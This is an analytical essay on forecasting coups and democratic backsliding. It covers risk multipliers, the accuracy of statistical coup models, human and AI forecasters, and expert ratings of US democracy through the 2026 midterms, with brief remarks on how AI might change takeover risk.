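*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) found that defeat in a war or an international crisis significantly raised a leader's risk of losing office irregularly, such as through a coup rather than an election. Victory in a crisis lowered this risk slightly, and victory in a war had no clear effect. The study covered 2,130 leaders from 1919 to 2003. In 10,938 leader-years, 478 of them lost office irregularly, or about 4.4 per 100 leader-years.

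Goemans's explanation resembles Singh's account of coups. After a defeat, everyone sees at the same time that the leader has failed, so each opponent can expect others to join a move against him. Officers may also fear losing their careers when the government reorganizes a beaten army.

Leaders who started a conflict were less likely to lose office irregularly, but leaders whose countries were attacked were not. One reason may be that a leader who chooses when to go to war can send disloyal troops to fight it. Idi Amin invaded Tanzania in 1978 when his soldiers pursued mutineers across the border, and contemporaries believed his main aim was to deal with his own army. In such cases the fear of a coup precedes the war, so a forecaster should not treat the war as the original cause of the coup risk.

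Wars can also bring down whole regimes. *War and the Fate of Regimes* (Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller, 1992) examined every country that fought an international war between 1816 and 1975. It linked violent regime change from within to the war's outcome, the country's losses and whether the country had started the war.

Military mobilization has been linked to both higher and lower coup risk. Cebotari and colleagues found that army recruitment rose at least two years before coups, and that coup risk was higher once the armed forces exceeded about 1% of the labour force. The larger armies may not have caused the coups, since rulers may have been recruiting because of an internal conflict or to protect themselves from a coup. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Piplani and Talmadge, 2015) linked prolonged wars between states to a lower risk of coups.

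Civil war is a more consistent warning sign. Nearly one in four coup attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war, although countries are at civil war far less than a quarter of the time. In the second round of tests by Gassebner and colleagues, each extra point on a scale of civil war magnitude added 0.14 percentage points to the monthly chance of a coup attempt. A war scoring 3 would therefore add about 5 percentage points to the chance of an attempt over a year.

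### New technology

New technology is harder to use in a forecast than war or recession, because its political effect can reverse when control of it changes hands. Radio in Germany is the best-documented case. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with and without access to radio. While the Weimar government controlled political news, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, pro-Nazi broadcasts reversed the effect before the last competitive election. An earlier version of the paper (Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues) found that one month of Nazi control had eliminated the whole anti-Nazi effect.

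Access to radio varied between districts for reasons largely unrelated to their politics, so comparing them shows how listening changed local votes. The comparison does not show whether the Nazis would have taken power in a Germany without radio, because every district had the same national government.

Adena and colleagues also found that anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective where anti-Semitism had long been strong, and backfired where it had been weak. Because the effect depended on listeners' existing views, forecasters have no basis for multiplying the risk by the same factor whenever a new medium appears. The German case suggests asking who can change what AI systems tell people about politics, and how quickly.

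Railways affected politics differently, by changing the size of armies. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argued that railways made it possible to move and supply mass armies, and that precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. The study measures how many soldiers states mobilized, not coups or democratic survival. It therefore supports the general claim that technology can change a ruler's need for people, but it doesn't show how much this would change the risk of a takeover. A later section examines that question for AI.

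Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in American labour markets with more exposure to industrial robots, after accounting for trade and other explanations. Like the research on financial crises, the study measures voting rather than democratic backsliding. It also covers only one election and one kind of machine, so it would be a weak basis for predicting how voters would respond if AI displaced office workers as well.

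AI could also cause output and employment to move in opposite directions. In past recessions, output fell while unemployment rose. If AI raised output while many people lost work, estimates of coup risk based on economic growth would fall even as public anger increased.

Rapid growth could also make control of the state more valuable. Cebotari and colleagues found that higher income from natural resources was associated with a greater risk of coups in sub-Saharan Africa, probably because whoever holds power controls the money. In the earlier model of a plotter's choice, if the gain from success and the loss from failure start out equal, doubling the gain lowers the minimum acceptable chance of success from one half to one third. More people would then find an attempt worthwhile, though a smaller share of attempts should succeed.

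### Turning effects into multipliers

A multiplier is the number a forecaster multiplies the base rate by to account for a condition. The table converts the estimates for coup attempts into multipliers, using the long-run rate of 4% a year for every condition except protests. *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters* (Gerling 2017), a study of 39 sub-Saharan African countries from 1990 to 2007, is the source for the protest figure. Gerling found that protests caused by drought added about 5.5 percentage points to the chance of a coup attempt, roughly doubling it.

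| Condition | Source | Added chance per year | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth falls by 7 points | Gassebner and colleagues | 1.2 points | 1.3 |
| Growth falls by 6–8 points, ordinary method | Kim | 0.08–0.6 points | 1.0–1.2 |
| Growth falls by 6–8 points because of weather | Kim | 9–11 points | 3.3–3.8 |
| Protests caused by drought | Gerling | 5.5 points | 2 |
| Civil war scoring 3 | Gassebner and colleagues | 5 points | 2.3 |
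| One government crisis | Gassebner and colleagues | 6.8 points | 2.7 |

The multiplier for government crises is probably too high, because some crises follow coups. For a severe but temporary recession in a poor country, a multiplier between 1.3 and 2 seems reasonable. That range gives some weight to Kim's argument about bad data without relying fully on the weather estimates. Defeat in war also justifies an increase, but the size of the increase is a matter of judgement.

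Multiplying several of these numbers together can greatly exaggerate the risk, because the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose a country's annual coup risk is 4% in years with mass protests and 2% in other years, and that recessions matter only because they bring protests. Protests occur in 80% of recession years and 20% of other years. The average risk is then

- in recession years: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 2% = 3.6%
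- in other years: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.4%

Suppose one researcher correctly estimates that recessions multiply the risk by 1.5, and another correctly estimates that protests multiply it by 2. A forecaster who sees both conditions and applies both multipliers to a base rate of 2% gets 6%, but the true risk in this example is 4%.

Starting from the country's average rate increases the error, because that average already includes bad years. If one year in five is a recession, the average risk is 2.64%. Applying both multipliers to it gives 7.9%, nearly twice the true figure. The two multipliers probably overlap in practice, because Kim found that slow growth raises coup risk partly by leading to protests.

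For a worked case, take a poor country that has had coup attempts before. Over the past decade, such countries had about 1.4 successful coups per 100 country-years. A drought then cuts growth by seven points, protesters fill the capital and the cabinet collapses. Multiplying the base rate by 3.5 for the recession, 2 for the protests and 2.7 for the government crisis gives

1.4% × 3.5 × 2 × 2.7 = 26%

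That is far too high, because even military regimes, with 16 attempts per 100 country-years, would have only about 8 successful coups if half of the attempts succeeded.

The recession, the protests and the fall of the cabinet are better treated as parts of one crisis. Gerling's doubling is a sensible starting point because it already describes protests triggered by a drought. The IMF finding that stresses can amplify one another is a reason to use a somewhat higher multiplier, perhaps 3. Multiplying 1.4% by 2 to 3 gives an estimate of 2.8–4.2% for the coming year, assuming the crisis changes the number of attempts but not their success rate. The estimate should fall back towards 1.4% as the crisis passes.

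The same crisis would add much less coup risk in a rich, old democracy, where the prior for a successful coup is about 0.1% a year. Even tripling that would give only 0.3%, which is within the uncertainty around the original figure.

None of these multipliers applies to takeovers by elected leaders, because all of them come from studies of coups. The research on financial crises justifies raising the estimated risk of such takeovers for about five years after a banking collapse, then gradually removing the increase, but it does not show how large the increase should be.

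## Statistical forecasting of coups and its accuracy

Multiplying risk factors by hand, as in the drought example, can count the same danger several times. A statistical model reduces this problem by estimating the weights of all the factors together from thousands of past country-years. Researchers have published yearly coup forecasts since 2012, which is long enough to check them against events.

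### How a forecast is made

*Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017*, a post on the forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics, explains how Andreas Beger and Michael Ward made their coup forecasts. They took coups from Powell and Thyne's data and collected predictors for each country and year, including regime type, the leader's time in power, income, infant mortality, phone and internet use, food prices and past coups. Most predictors describe the previous year, because a real forecast cannot use data from the year it covers.

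Beger and Ward fitted two kinds of model to the years 1960–2006. Lasso is a form of regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a random sample of the data, and averages their answers. For each country they averaged the two models' estimates, once for successful coups and once for failed attempts. The chance of any attempt is then

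1 − (1 − chance of a success) × (1 − chance of a failure)

For Turkey in 2017 the two chances were 4% and 6%, which gives 9.8%.

Finally, they tested the models on data from 2007–2016. This step matters because a flexible model can fit past data almost perfectly by memorizing it. Information from the future can also leak into a test, which is partly why Beger and Ward left out the time until the next election. Ghana held an election in 1969 because of a coup in 1966, so including the date of that election in the data for 1965 would have given the model a clue that nobody had at the time.

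### Why most alarms are false

A model produces probabilities, and someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. Suppose coups occur in 2% of country-years, and a model flags 80% of the country-years with coups and 10% of those without. In 1,000 country-years, it would flag 16 of the 20 with coups and 98 of the 980 without, so only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14%, would be correct.

This share is the model's precision. If b is the base rate, r the share of coups caught (called recall) and f the share of quiet cases wrongly flagged, precision is

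b × r / [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

The table keeps r at 80% and f at 10% and changes only the base rate, using rates from earlier sections.

| Cases | Base rate per year | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts against military regimes | 16% | 60% |
| Coup attempts, all countries since 1950 | 4% | 25% |
| Successful coups, all countries since 1950 | 2% | 14% |
| Coup attempts, all countries in the past decade | 1.3% | 9.5% |
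| Successful coups in rich, old democracies | 0.1% | 0.8% |

(A real model would find it harder to tell one military regime from another than to tell Niger from Denmark, so the first row is optimistic.)

Researchers usually report a different measure, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots r against f for every possible alarm threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen coup case a higher score than a randomly chosen quiet case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The example's single threshold gives one point on the curve. If straight lines join that point to the ends of the curve, the area is (1 + 0.8 − 0.1) / 2, or 0.85. A model can therefore score 0.85, about as high as published models, while 86% of its alarms are false. Because each comparison pairs one coup with one quiet case, the area does not fall when quiet cases far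 outnumber coups.

Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, tested a monthly model on 8 country-months with an irregular leader change and 3,764 without one. The area under the ROC curve was 0.839, so on average the model rated about 600 country-months without a change as riskier than each one with a change. It classified 99.2% of country-months correctly, but always predicting no change would have been correct for 99.8%.

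The area under the precision–recall curve is more informative for rare events. It is roughly the model's average precision as the threshold falls, and random guessing gives a score equal to the base rate.

| Forecast | Event | Test years | Base rate | ROC area | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Heuristics, for 2017 | Coup attempt | 2007–2016 | Under 4% | 0.81 | 0.05 |
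| Predictive Heuristics, for 2020 | Coup attempt | 2010–2019 | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Cebotari and colleagues | Coup attempt | 2020–2022 | About 1.7% | 0.88 | Not reported |
| V-Dem | Fall to a less democratic regime type within two years | 2010–2019 | About 4% | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The 2020 forecasts scored about four times as high as guessing on the precision–recall measure, but the test contained only 18 cases with a coup attempt, so chance results in a few cases could change the score considerably.

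A forecast with low precision can still be useful, since a 14% chance of a coup is seven times the base rate in the example. As the student project at LSE notes, the right threshold depends on how harmful a missed coup is compared with a false alarm. If a precaution fully prevents the loss from a coup, it is worth taking at 14% whenever that loss is more than about seven times the precaution's cost.

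### From the task force to the IMF

Much of the early work came from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. Its best-known model, which Jack Goldstone and co-authors published in 2010, forecast civil wars, democratic collapses and other breakdowns of government. It used only four variables. The most important was a classification of regimes that singled out partial democracies with factional politics. The model separated unstable from stable countries two years ahead with more than 80% accuracy.

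That figure comes from a case-control design, in which researchers match each crisis with a few quiet cases chosen at random. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of crises and 80% of quiet cases. With three quiet cases for each crisis, 57% of its alarms are correct. If crises occur in 2% of cases, as they might in the real world, 7.5% of its alarms are correct.

Beger and colleagues built their monthly model for the same task force. It covered all irregular leader changes, about a third of which were classic military coups. They combined seven smaller models, each with one equation for whether a country was at risk at all and another for how soon a change might come. The model of unrest spreading from neighbouring countries had 68% of the weight.

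Their report of 8 May 2014 listed Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand as the countries most at risk between April and September. Thailand's army seized power two weeks later. *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) describes how the team issued a new six-month forecast every month during 2015. Each came out five days to two weeks into the period it covered.

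Yemen shows the limits of this approach. In January 2015 Houthi rebels drove President Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi to resign, though he withdrew his resignation a month later. According to Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015), Yemen was no longer among the five countries most at risk in the forecast for January to June. Even the leader most at risk, Burkina Faso's, had a forecast probability of only 5.8% of being forced from power in those six months. The country's presidential guard attempted a coup in September, after the forecast period had ended.

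*Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger 2017) estimated the risk of a coup attempt that year in 161 countries and ranked Burundi highest, at 12%. The risks added up to about five expected attempts, which Ward and Beger warned was probably too many because the models were fitted to data from decades when coups were more common. By Powell and Thyne's definition there was one attempt, in Zimbabwe. If five had been the true average, a year with one or none would occur only about 4% of the time. The probabilities were therefore too high, as Ward and Beger had warned, though the ranking may have been sound.

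CoupCast, from the non-profit One Earth Future, estimated the coup risk for every national leader each month. In 2019, The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called it perhaps the most rigorous forecast of its kind. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, it combined a random forest with several regressions and was trained on about 600 positive cases. One Earth Future had more than 130,000 leader-months of data by then, so fewer than 1 in 200 could have been positive. Monthly forecasts make the problem of false alarms worse. If a 2% yearly risk is spread evenly over twelve months, only 1.3% of the monthly alarms from the model in the earlier example are correct.

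CoupCast forecast upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021, and both countries had coups that year. But One Earth Future's director came to doubt that the forecasts influenced policy, and in December 2021 the organization handed the project to the University of Central Florida.

For their 2024 IMF model, Cebotari and colleagues used 55 predictors and compared a random forest with XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They trained both on data up to 2009 and tested them on the next two years, then repeated this with the cutoff moved forward two years at a time. They used the better-performing model to make forecasts for 2020–2022.

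### What is running in 2025 and 2026

Most of the public forecasts have lapsed. Jonathan Powell, of Powell and Thyne, now directs CoupCast at the University of Kentucky. He planned a relaunch for spring 2025, but the project's public estimates end in August 2021. Beger and Ward's yearly coup forecasts seem to have stopped with 2020.

V-Dem's *V-Forecast* estimated the chance that a country would drop at least one step within two years on a four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy. It used more than 400 variables, and its latest forecasts are for 2022–2023. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.45, about nine times that of the coup models, partly because these drops have a higher base rate than coups. Another reason is probably that a country's scores often decline for years before it drops a step, whereas coup plotters try to hide their plans. This suggests that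 gradual autocratization is much easier to forecast than a coup, although coups caused some of the transitions in V-Dem's data.

EIFO, Denmark's state export credit fund, developed a model with advice from Aarhus University to judge the risk of lending abroad. EIFO's *Breaking point* (2025) scores countries separately for coup attempts, mass protests and two levels of anti-government violence. In September 2025 it reported elevated coup risk in the Sahel, parts of southern Africa, Myanmar and Thailand. It gives only each country's rank, so readers cannot check whether its probabilities are too high or too low.

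The LSE students' model uses data up to 2024 and compares each country with similar past cases. For Burkina Faso in 2022, nine of the ten most similar cases were followed by coups. The students also measure how far a country's score has risen above its own average. Haiti's 2024 score was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call relatively low, but it was 1.57 standard deviations above Haiti's average. They report that a coup followed within weeks, although the event does not meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup.

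The students' scores are better read as a ranking than as probabilities, because a probability of 0.3 would be more than seven times the long-run rate of coup attempts. A rise of at least 1.57 standard deviations is not rare, since about nine of the 150 countries would show one in any given year if scores follow a normal distribution.

### Checking the models against the coups of 2020–2026

Ten countries had at least one coup attempt between January 2020 and early September 2023. The IMF model placed nine of them, all in sub-Saharan Africa, among its 25 riskiest countries. The tenth was Myanmar. A random selection of 25 from the 192 countries would have included one or two of the ten.

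This result is impressive but partly benefits from hindsight. The ranking averages the forecasts for three years, and the later forecasts used data through 2021. Mali's coup in August 2020 could therefore have raised its position. The other 16 countries on the list had no coup attempt in that period. Because of political sensitivity, Cebotari and colleagues did not publish the results for high-risk countries without a coup, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them had one later.

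EIFO reports that its model had also ranked the countries of Africa's "coup belt" well above the global median before their recent coups, and mostly in the top quarter. The four coup attempts since its September 2025 report are a stricter test. Two were in coup belt countries, Niger and Guinea-Bissau. The report's text does not name Madagascar, whose government fell within weeks of the report, or Benin, where an attempt failed in December after Nigeria's air force intervened.

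These models should also be compared with a simple rule that flags every country that has ever had a coup attempt. By the end of 2015, the rule flagged 96 of 179 countries, and 13 of the 14 successful coups in the decade from December 2016 took place in those countries. The rule's ROC area is about 0.70. The 2020 forecasts from Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* scored 0.78 for successful coups in their own test. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but a large part of the models' skill seems to come from knowing where coups have happened before.

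Timing is much harder to predict. Cebotari and colleagues say their model picks up lasting differences between countries more than short-term pressures, and both EIFO and the LSE students say their models cannot predict exactly when a crisis will come. Turkey's July 2016 coup attempt is a partial exception. In a retrospective test, Ward and Beger's model did not rank Turkey as a high risk for 2015. For 2016, it ranked Turkey 26th for any attempt and 11th for a failed one, so a list of the top ten countries would still have left it out.

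Even a perfect estimate of yearly risk would leave the date of a coup attempt very uncertain. A country with a steady 10% chance each year has a 35% chance of going a whole decade without an attempt. Thailand, Burundi, Turkey, the Central African Republic and Chad were all high on the 2017 list. Of these, only Chad has had a successful coup since, in 2021.

The LSE model missed the attacks on the US Capitol in 2021 and on Brazil's government buildings in 2023. Neither was a coup attempt by Powell and Thyne's definition, so a forecaster who uses that definition should not count them as errors. The students still usefully point out that their model measures conditions such as military influence and regime type, which reveal little about a crisis that begins with political rhetoric.

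### Models and human forecasters

Human forecasters and models are difficult to compare directly because they have rarely forecast the same event. Human forecasters usually estimate the chance of a coup somewhere in a region, while models rank individual countries.

In January 2025, 44 participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative put the chance of a successful coup in Africa within six months at 43%, but none occurred. The initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2025) ran from April to October and had a final forecast of 28% from 69 participants. It resolved as "yes" when soldiers took power in Madagascar.

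The Brier score measures such errors by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The crowd's two forecasts score 0.18 and 0.52, an average of 0.35. A forecaster who used the African rate since 2000, about one successful coup a year, would have answered 39% both times and averaged 0.26. The base rate did better on these two questions, but two are far too few to show that it generally does. The questions also counted self-coups.

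On the forecasting site Metaculus, 97 people gave a 30% chance to a successful coup in Africa or Latin America during the last six weeks of 2025. Africa's rate since 2020, about 1.6 successful coups a year, implied a chance of roughly 18%. The organizers annulled the question, Metaculus' *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025), on 19 November, a week before Guinea-Bissau's coup, so the forecast was never scored. An earlier Metaculus forecast about the United States was scored, and the 9% chance it gave to an "attempted coup" rating proved far too low.

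Beger and Ward argue that country experts know more than a model about any one country, but each expert can point to worrying signs in their own, and a model offers a consistent way to compare countries. This suggests using a model to choose which countries to watch, and people to look for signs that a coup attempt is near.

### Conditions the models have never seen

All these tests use later years in which the world was much the same as in the years used to build the models. The models also had little data on some of the states where forecasts would be most useful. Beger and Ward's data leave out about 30% of coup attempts since 1960, mostly because figures such as income were missing, often for newly independent states. EIFO cannot score Afghanistan, Yemen, Somalia or South Sudan for similar reasons.

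Coup forecasts may become less accurate when conditions change. Coups had become rarer after the Cold War, and a model trained mostly on earlier decades predicted five attempts for 2017, when there was one. A random forest is particularly limited in this respect because its forecasts are averages of past outcomes, so it cannot extend a trend beyond the range of its training data.

Replacing soldiers with machines would be a larger change, and these forecasts might not reflect it at all. Beger and Ward left out the size, budget and structure of the armed forces because the data had too many gaps. If a country automated its entire army, their estimate of its coup risk would stay the same until something else in the data changed.

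## Expert ratings and forecasts of the United States since 2016

Almost no rich, old democracy has broken down, so there is little evidence for statistical models to use about what happens when one starts to decline. The United States now provides some of that evidence. It also matters more than most countries for AI scenarios because most leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Many of the people best placed to stage an AI-enabled coup would therefore face American courts, soldiers and voters.

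### The ratings

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, ran its first survey in February 2017. It invited 9,820 political scientists at 511 American institutions, and 1,571 replied, according to its *Our Work*. Later samples of political scientists have been smaller. Its latest survey, reported in *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), polled 568 political scientists and 2,750 members of the public in July 2026.

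Political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The ratings began in May 2017, according to Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America*, so none predate Donald Trump's first term. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* reports that the average stayed between 60 and 70 throughout that term and Joe Biden's presidency, then fell to a record low of 53 in April 2025.

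V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. It combines the quality of elections with the strength of courts, legislatures and civil liberties.

| Year | Bright Line Watch experts | V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | No survey | 0.85 |
| 2020 | 61 (October) | 0.73 |
| 2024 | 67 (November) | 0.75 |
| 2025 | 53 (April) | 0.57 |
| 2026 | 60 (July) | Not yet published |

For comparison, the political scientists recently gave Mexico 60, Poland 63, Britain 83 and Canada 88.

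Freedom House, which scores countries out of 100, lowered the United States from 89 for 2016 to 83 for 2020, but still rated the country "Free". Polity, which runs from −10 to 10, gave the country 8 for 2016 and 5 for 2020, one point below Polity's threshold for a democracy, then returned the score to 8 for 2021. In 2025 the Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, announced a drop of eight points, which it attributed to what it called a presidential coup.

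### V-Dem's findings for 2025

The fall from 0.75 to 0.57 is a loss of 24% in one year. It moved the United States from 20th to 51st among 179 countries and ended its status as a liberal democracy. It is the largest one-year fall in V-Dem's American data, which begin in 1789. Nord and colleagues calculate that Hungary took more than four years to decline as much under Viktor Orbán, and that India and Turkey took about a decade.

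| Component (0 to 1) | Earlier score | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression and the media | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |

Legislative constraints fell the most, by 29%, which Nord and colleagues describe as a third. On a separate scale from 0 to 4, the experts lowered their score for oversight of the executive from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025. The 2025 score means they thought Congress was unlikely to question illegal or unethical conduct. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor.

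V-Dem's electoral scores were the same in 2025 as in 2024, but this is weak evidence that elections were unaffected, because V-Dem reassesses most of these scores only in election years.

### Can the ratings be trusted?

Most American political scientists lean left, so their ratings may partly reflect dislike of a Republican president. Partisanship clearly affects the public's ratings. In early 2026, Republicans rated American democracy at 64 and Democrats rated it at 45. Partisanship also affects how people remember past years. Democrats gave 2024 an average of 62 at the time, but 52 when Bright Line Watch asked them to look back in July 2026.

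Partisanship alone does not explain the experts' ratings, however. Their July average was 60, ten points above Democrats' average and almost the same as Republicans'. They also expected a rating of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican wins without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican wins with it. These forecasts suggest that the experts worry much more about Trump's movement than about Republican government in general.

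In a survey in early 2026, federal judges, lawyers and law professors also reported a serious erosion of the rule of law. This helps to answer the charge that such findings merely reflect political scientists' bias, although lawyers may have political leanings too.

The ratings' sudden changes are a better reason to doubt them. The experts' average fell from 67 to 55 between November 2024 and February 2025, when Trump had been back in office for only a few weeks. The experts were probably reacting partly to what they expected him to do. In the following winter's survey, ratings began at 60 but dropped after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The operation raised questions about presidential power, but it had little to do with most of what makes a country democratic.

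V-Dem's scores could also be volatile because it has few experts per country. The figures from Marquardt and colleagues imply an average of about nine, so a few people changing their minds could noticeably move a score. But V-Dem publishes margins of error that reflect disagreement among its experts, and the fall in the American score exceeded them.

In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators criticized the report for inflated language and for relying on arbitrary boundaries between regime types. But they confirmed that the United States had its largest annual decline on the index, in a year when only four of 179 countries had a statistically significant change.

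The indices all show that American democracy has weakened since 2016, but they differ on whether and when the United States stopped being a democracy. On Polity's scale, it fell below the threshold for democracy briefly in 2020 and again in 2025, while V-Dem has never classed the modern United States as an autocracy. The political scientists were also divided in July, when 55% described a system with free and fair elections and moderate checks on power, and 41% described one with unfair elections and weak checks.

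The decline is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain. Agreement among the raters is weaker evidence than it looks because they follow the same news and read one another's work.

### Forecasts and their results

Forecasts are easier to check than ratings. In a December 2024 study, Bright Line Watch checked experts' earlier forecasts of 69 events that would clearly have harmed democracy against what happened. On average, 254 experts had forecast each event. The experts had generally been too pessimistic, so Bright Line Watch now also publishes "calibrated" forecasts, which correct for this pessimism.

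In December 2025 it launched the U.S. Democracy Threat Index on Metaculus, a set of questions about possible attacks on democratic principles. Of 37 events forecasters were tracking for 2025–2026, 11 had occurred by August 2026. A federal court had held part of the executive branch in contempt, the White House had told agencies to target at least three prominent critics, and Congress had passed new limits on voting or registration.

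Four of the 11 events had occurred before the index opened. Of the other seven, five were the ones Metaculus forecasters had considered most likely. The forecasters gave the remaining two probabilities of 13% and 7%, mainly because they overlooked facts. For example, a former vice admiral had already begun a campaign for Congress within six months of leaving active duty, which met the terms of a question about military leaders entering politics.

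Three AI forecasting systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, answered many of the same questions. All three have ranked in the top ten of recent Metaculus tournaments. Preseen and FutureSearch detected the vice admiral's campaign before most human forecasters did.

| Event | Period | Metaculus | AI systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader enters politics | 2025–2026 | 7% | 24–100% | Happened |
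| Agency gives a $100 million benefit to a firm after a $1 million payment to a group linked to the president | 2025–2026 | 13% | 31–97% | Happened |
| Investigation or prosecution of a leading opposition figure | 2025–2026 | 45% | 41–89% | Unresolved in August |
| Officials tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 2025–2026 | 19% | 8–67% | Unresolved in August |
| Officials tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 2027–2028 | 45% | 11–17% | Open |
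| At least two losing candidates for governor or senator in competitive races refuse to concede | 2026 | 17% | 26–42% | No refusals reported by 9 November |

Small differences in a question's wording can decide its result. Metaculus first ruled that federal troops had deployed on unusual missions in three or more large cities, then annulled the question and opened a new version in July. Preseen's 67% figure on court orders also came from its reading of past events, which Bright Line Watch did not think met the criteria.

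Human and AI forecasts correlate much more closely for 2027–2028, which has not begun (0.88), than for 2025–2026 (0.30). They still differ over base rates. To estimate the chance that the Justice Department will investigate or prosecute a leading opponent, a forecaster could use the decades since Watergate, when this was rare, or 2025–2026, when the department pursued several of the president's critics. The choice depends on whether the forecaster expects the old norms to return.

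Bright Line Watch also separates attempts from successes, much as the formula a × s does for coups. Its calibrated experts give a 24% chance that the president or another official will tell law enforcement to ignore a court order in 2027–2028. If that happens, experts see a 43% chance that nobody will carry out the order before the next inauguration. The chance of successful defiance is then

24% × 43% ≈ 10%

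The 43% may be too high, because nobody has yet tested the experts' record on conditional forecasts of this kind.

### The November 2026 midterms

In March, Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) warned that a bill requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote, and a Supreme Court case on birthright citizenship, could threaten electoral democracy. The Court later upheld birthright citizenship. Before the midterm elections, 55% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were confident the vote would be fair and accurate, down from 61% in 2024.

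In September, the political scientist Frances Lee predicted that the elections would follow normal midterm patterns, a forecast she called "falsifiable optimism". In an interview after the vote, *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee 2026), she concluded that she had been too cautious. Turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century, and the president's party lost seats, as it usually does.

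The Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. In September, the German Marshall Fund's *The US Midterm Elections Enter the Homestretch* (2026) had predicted a Democratic House majority, but with gains that redrawn districts might limit to 15–20 seats. Some of the new maps backfired. North Carolina's Republicans had designed theirs to win 11 of 14 seats, but early results suggested that Democrats would hold ten. Republicans had spread their voters across more districts, which made them vulnerable to a large swing.

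Trump had suggested that he might call a bad result rigged, but he accepted the outcome and congratulated the Democrats. Losing candidates had conceded by 9 November, while officials were still counting votes in the closest races. Van Green (2026), in *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration*, found that nearly all Democratic voters and 81% of Republican voters were confident that their own votes had been counted accurately.

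These results are good evidence that American elections still work, but a landslide is an easy test of whether losers will concede. Overturning it would have required reversing many results in many states, and Trump was not on the ballot. A president and his supporters would have a stronger motive to resist a narrow defeat in a presidential election, and fewer results to overturn.

McFaul (2026) overstates the evidence in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* when he writes that the result ensures that any further attempts by Trump to undermine democratic institutions will fail. Congress can investigate the president and refuse him money, but many events on the threat index were actions the executive branch took alone, such as pardons and prosecutions. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his vetoes.

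The public seems to want some restraint from both sides. *In Wake of Democrats' Midterm Victory* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) reports a survey of 10,247 adults from 9 to 15 November. More people thought investigating the administration was right (32%) than wrong (19%), but 67% worried more that Democrats would investigate too much than too little. Among Republicans, 53% wanted Trump to try to work with Democratic leaders, up from 37% in January.

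Bright Line Watch's latest expert ratings are from before the election. In the summer, Metaculus forecasters expected the average to fall from 60 to 51 by the end of the year, while Mantic and FutureSearch each forecast 56. All three forecasts now look too low, since experts' ratings also seem to have risen after the contested off-year elections of November 2025.

V-Dem's 2026 data will include new scores for elections. Any recovery in legislative constraints will probably take longer, because the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. If the Electoral Democracy Index rises by 0.03 in a single year, the episode method will classify the American episode as over and the United States as a democracy that survived it.

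### Updating the American rate

The United States has had two declines of more than 0.10 on the Liberal Democracy Index since 1965, when most scholars say it became a full democracy. Two in 60 years is 3.3% a year. Both began under the same president or during his campaign to return, so a forecaster could reasonably count them as one, which gives 1.7%. Either figure is close to the 2.7% chance that an average democracy entered an episode of decline each year between 1993 and 2019, though that figure uses a different index. The country's wealth and the age of its democracy have therefore given it little visible protection against entering a decline.

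The risk of breakdown depends on which reference class the country now belongs to. If it is still an ordinary old democracy, the earlier estimate of 0.2–1% a year applies. The midterms support this reading, because voters removed the president's party from power in Congress and the president accepted the result.

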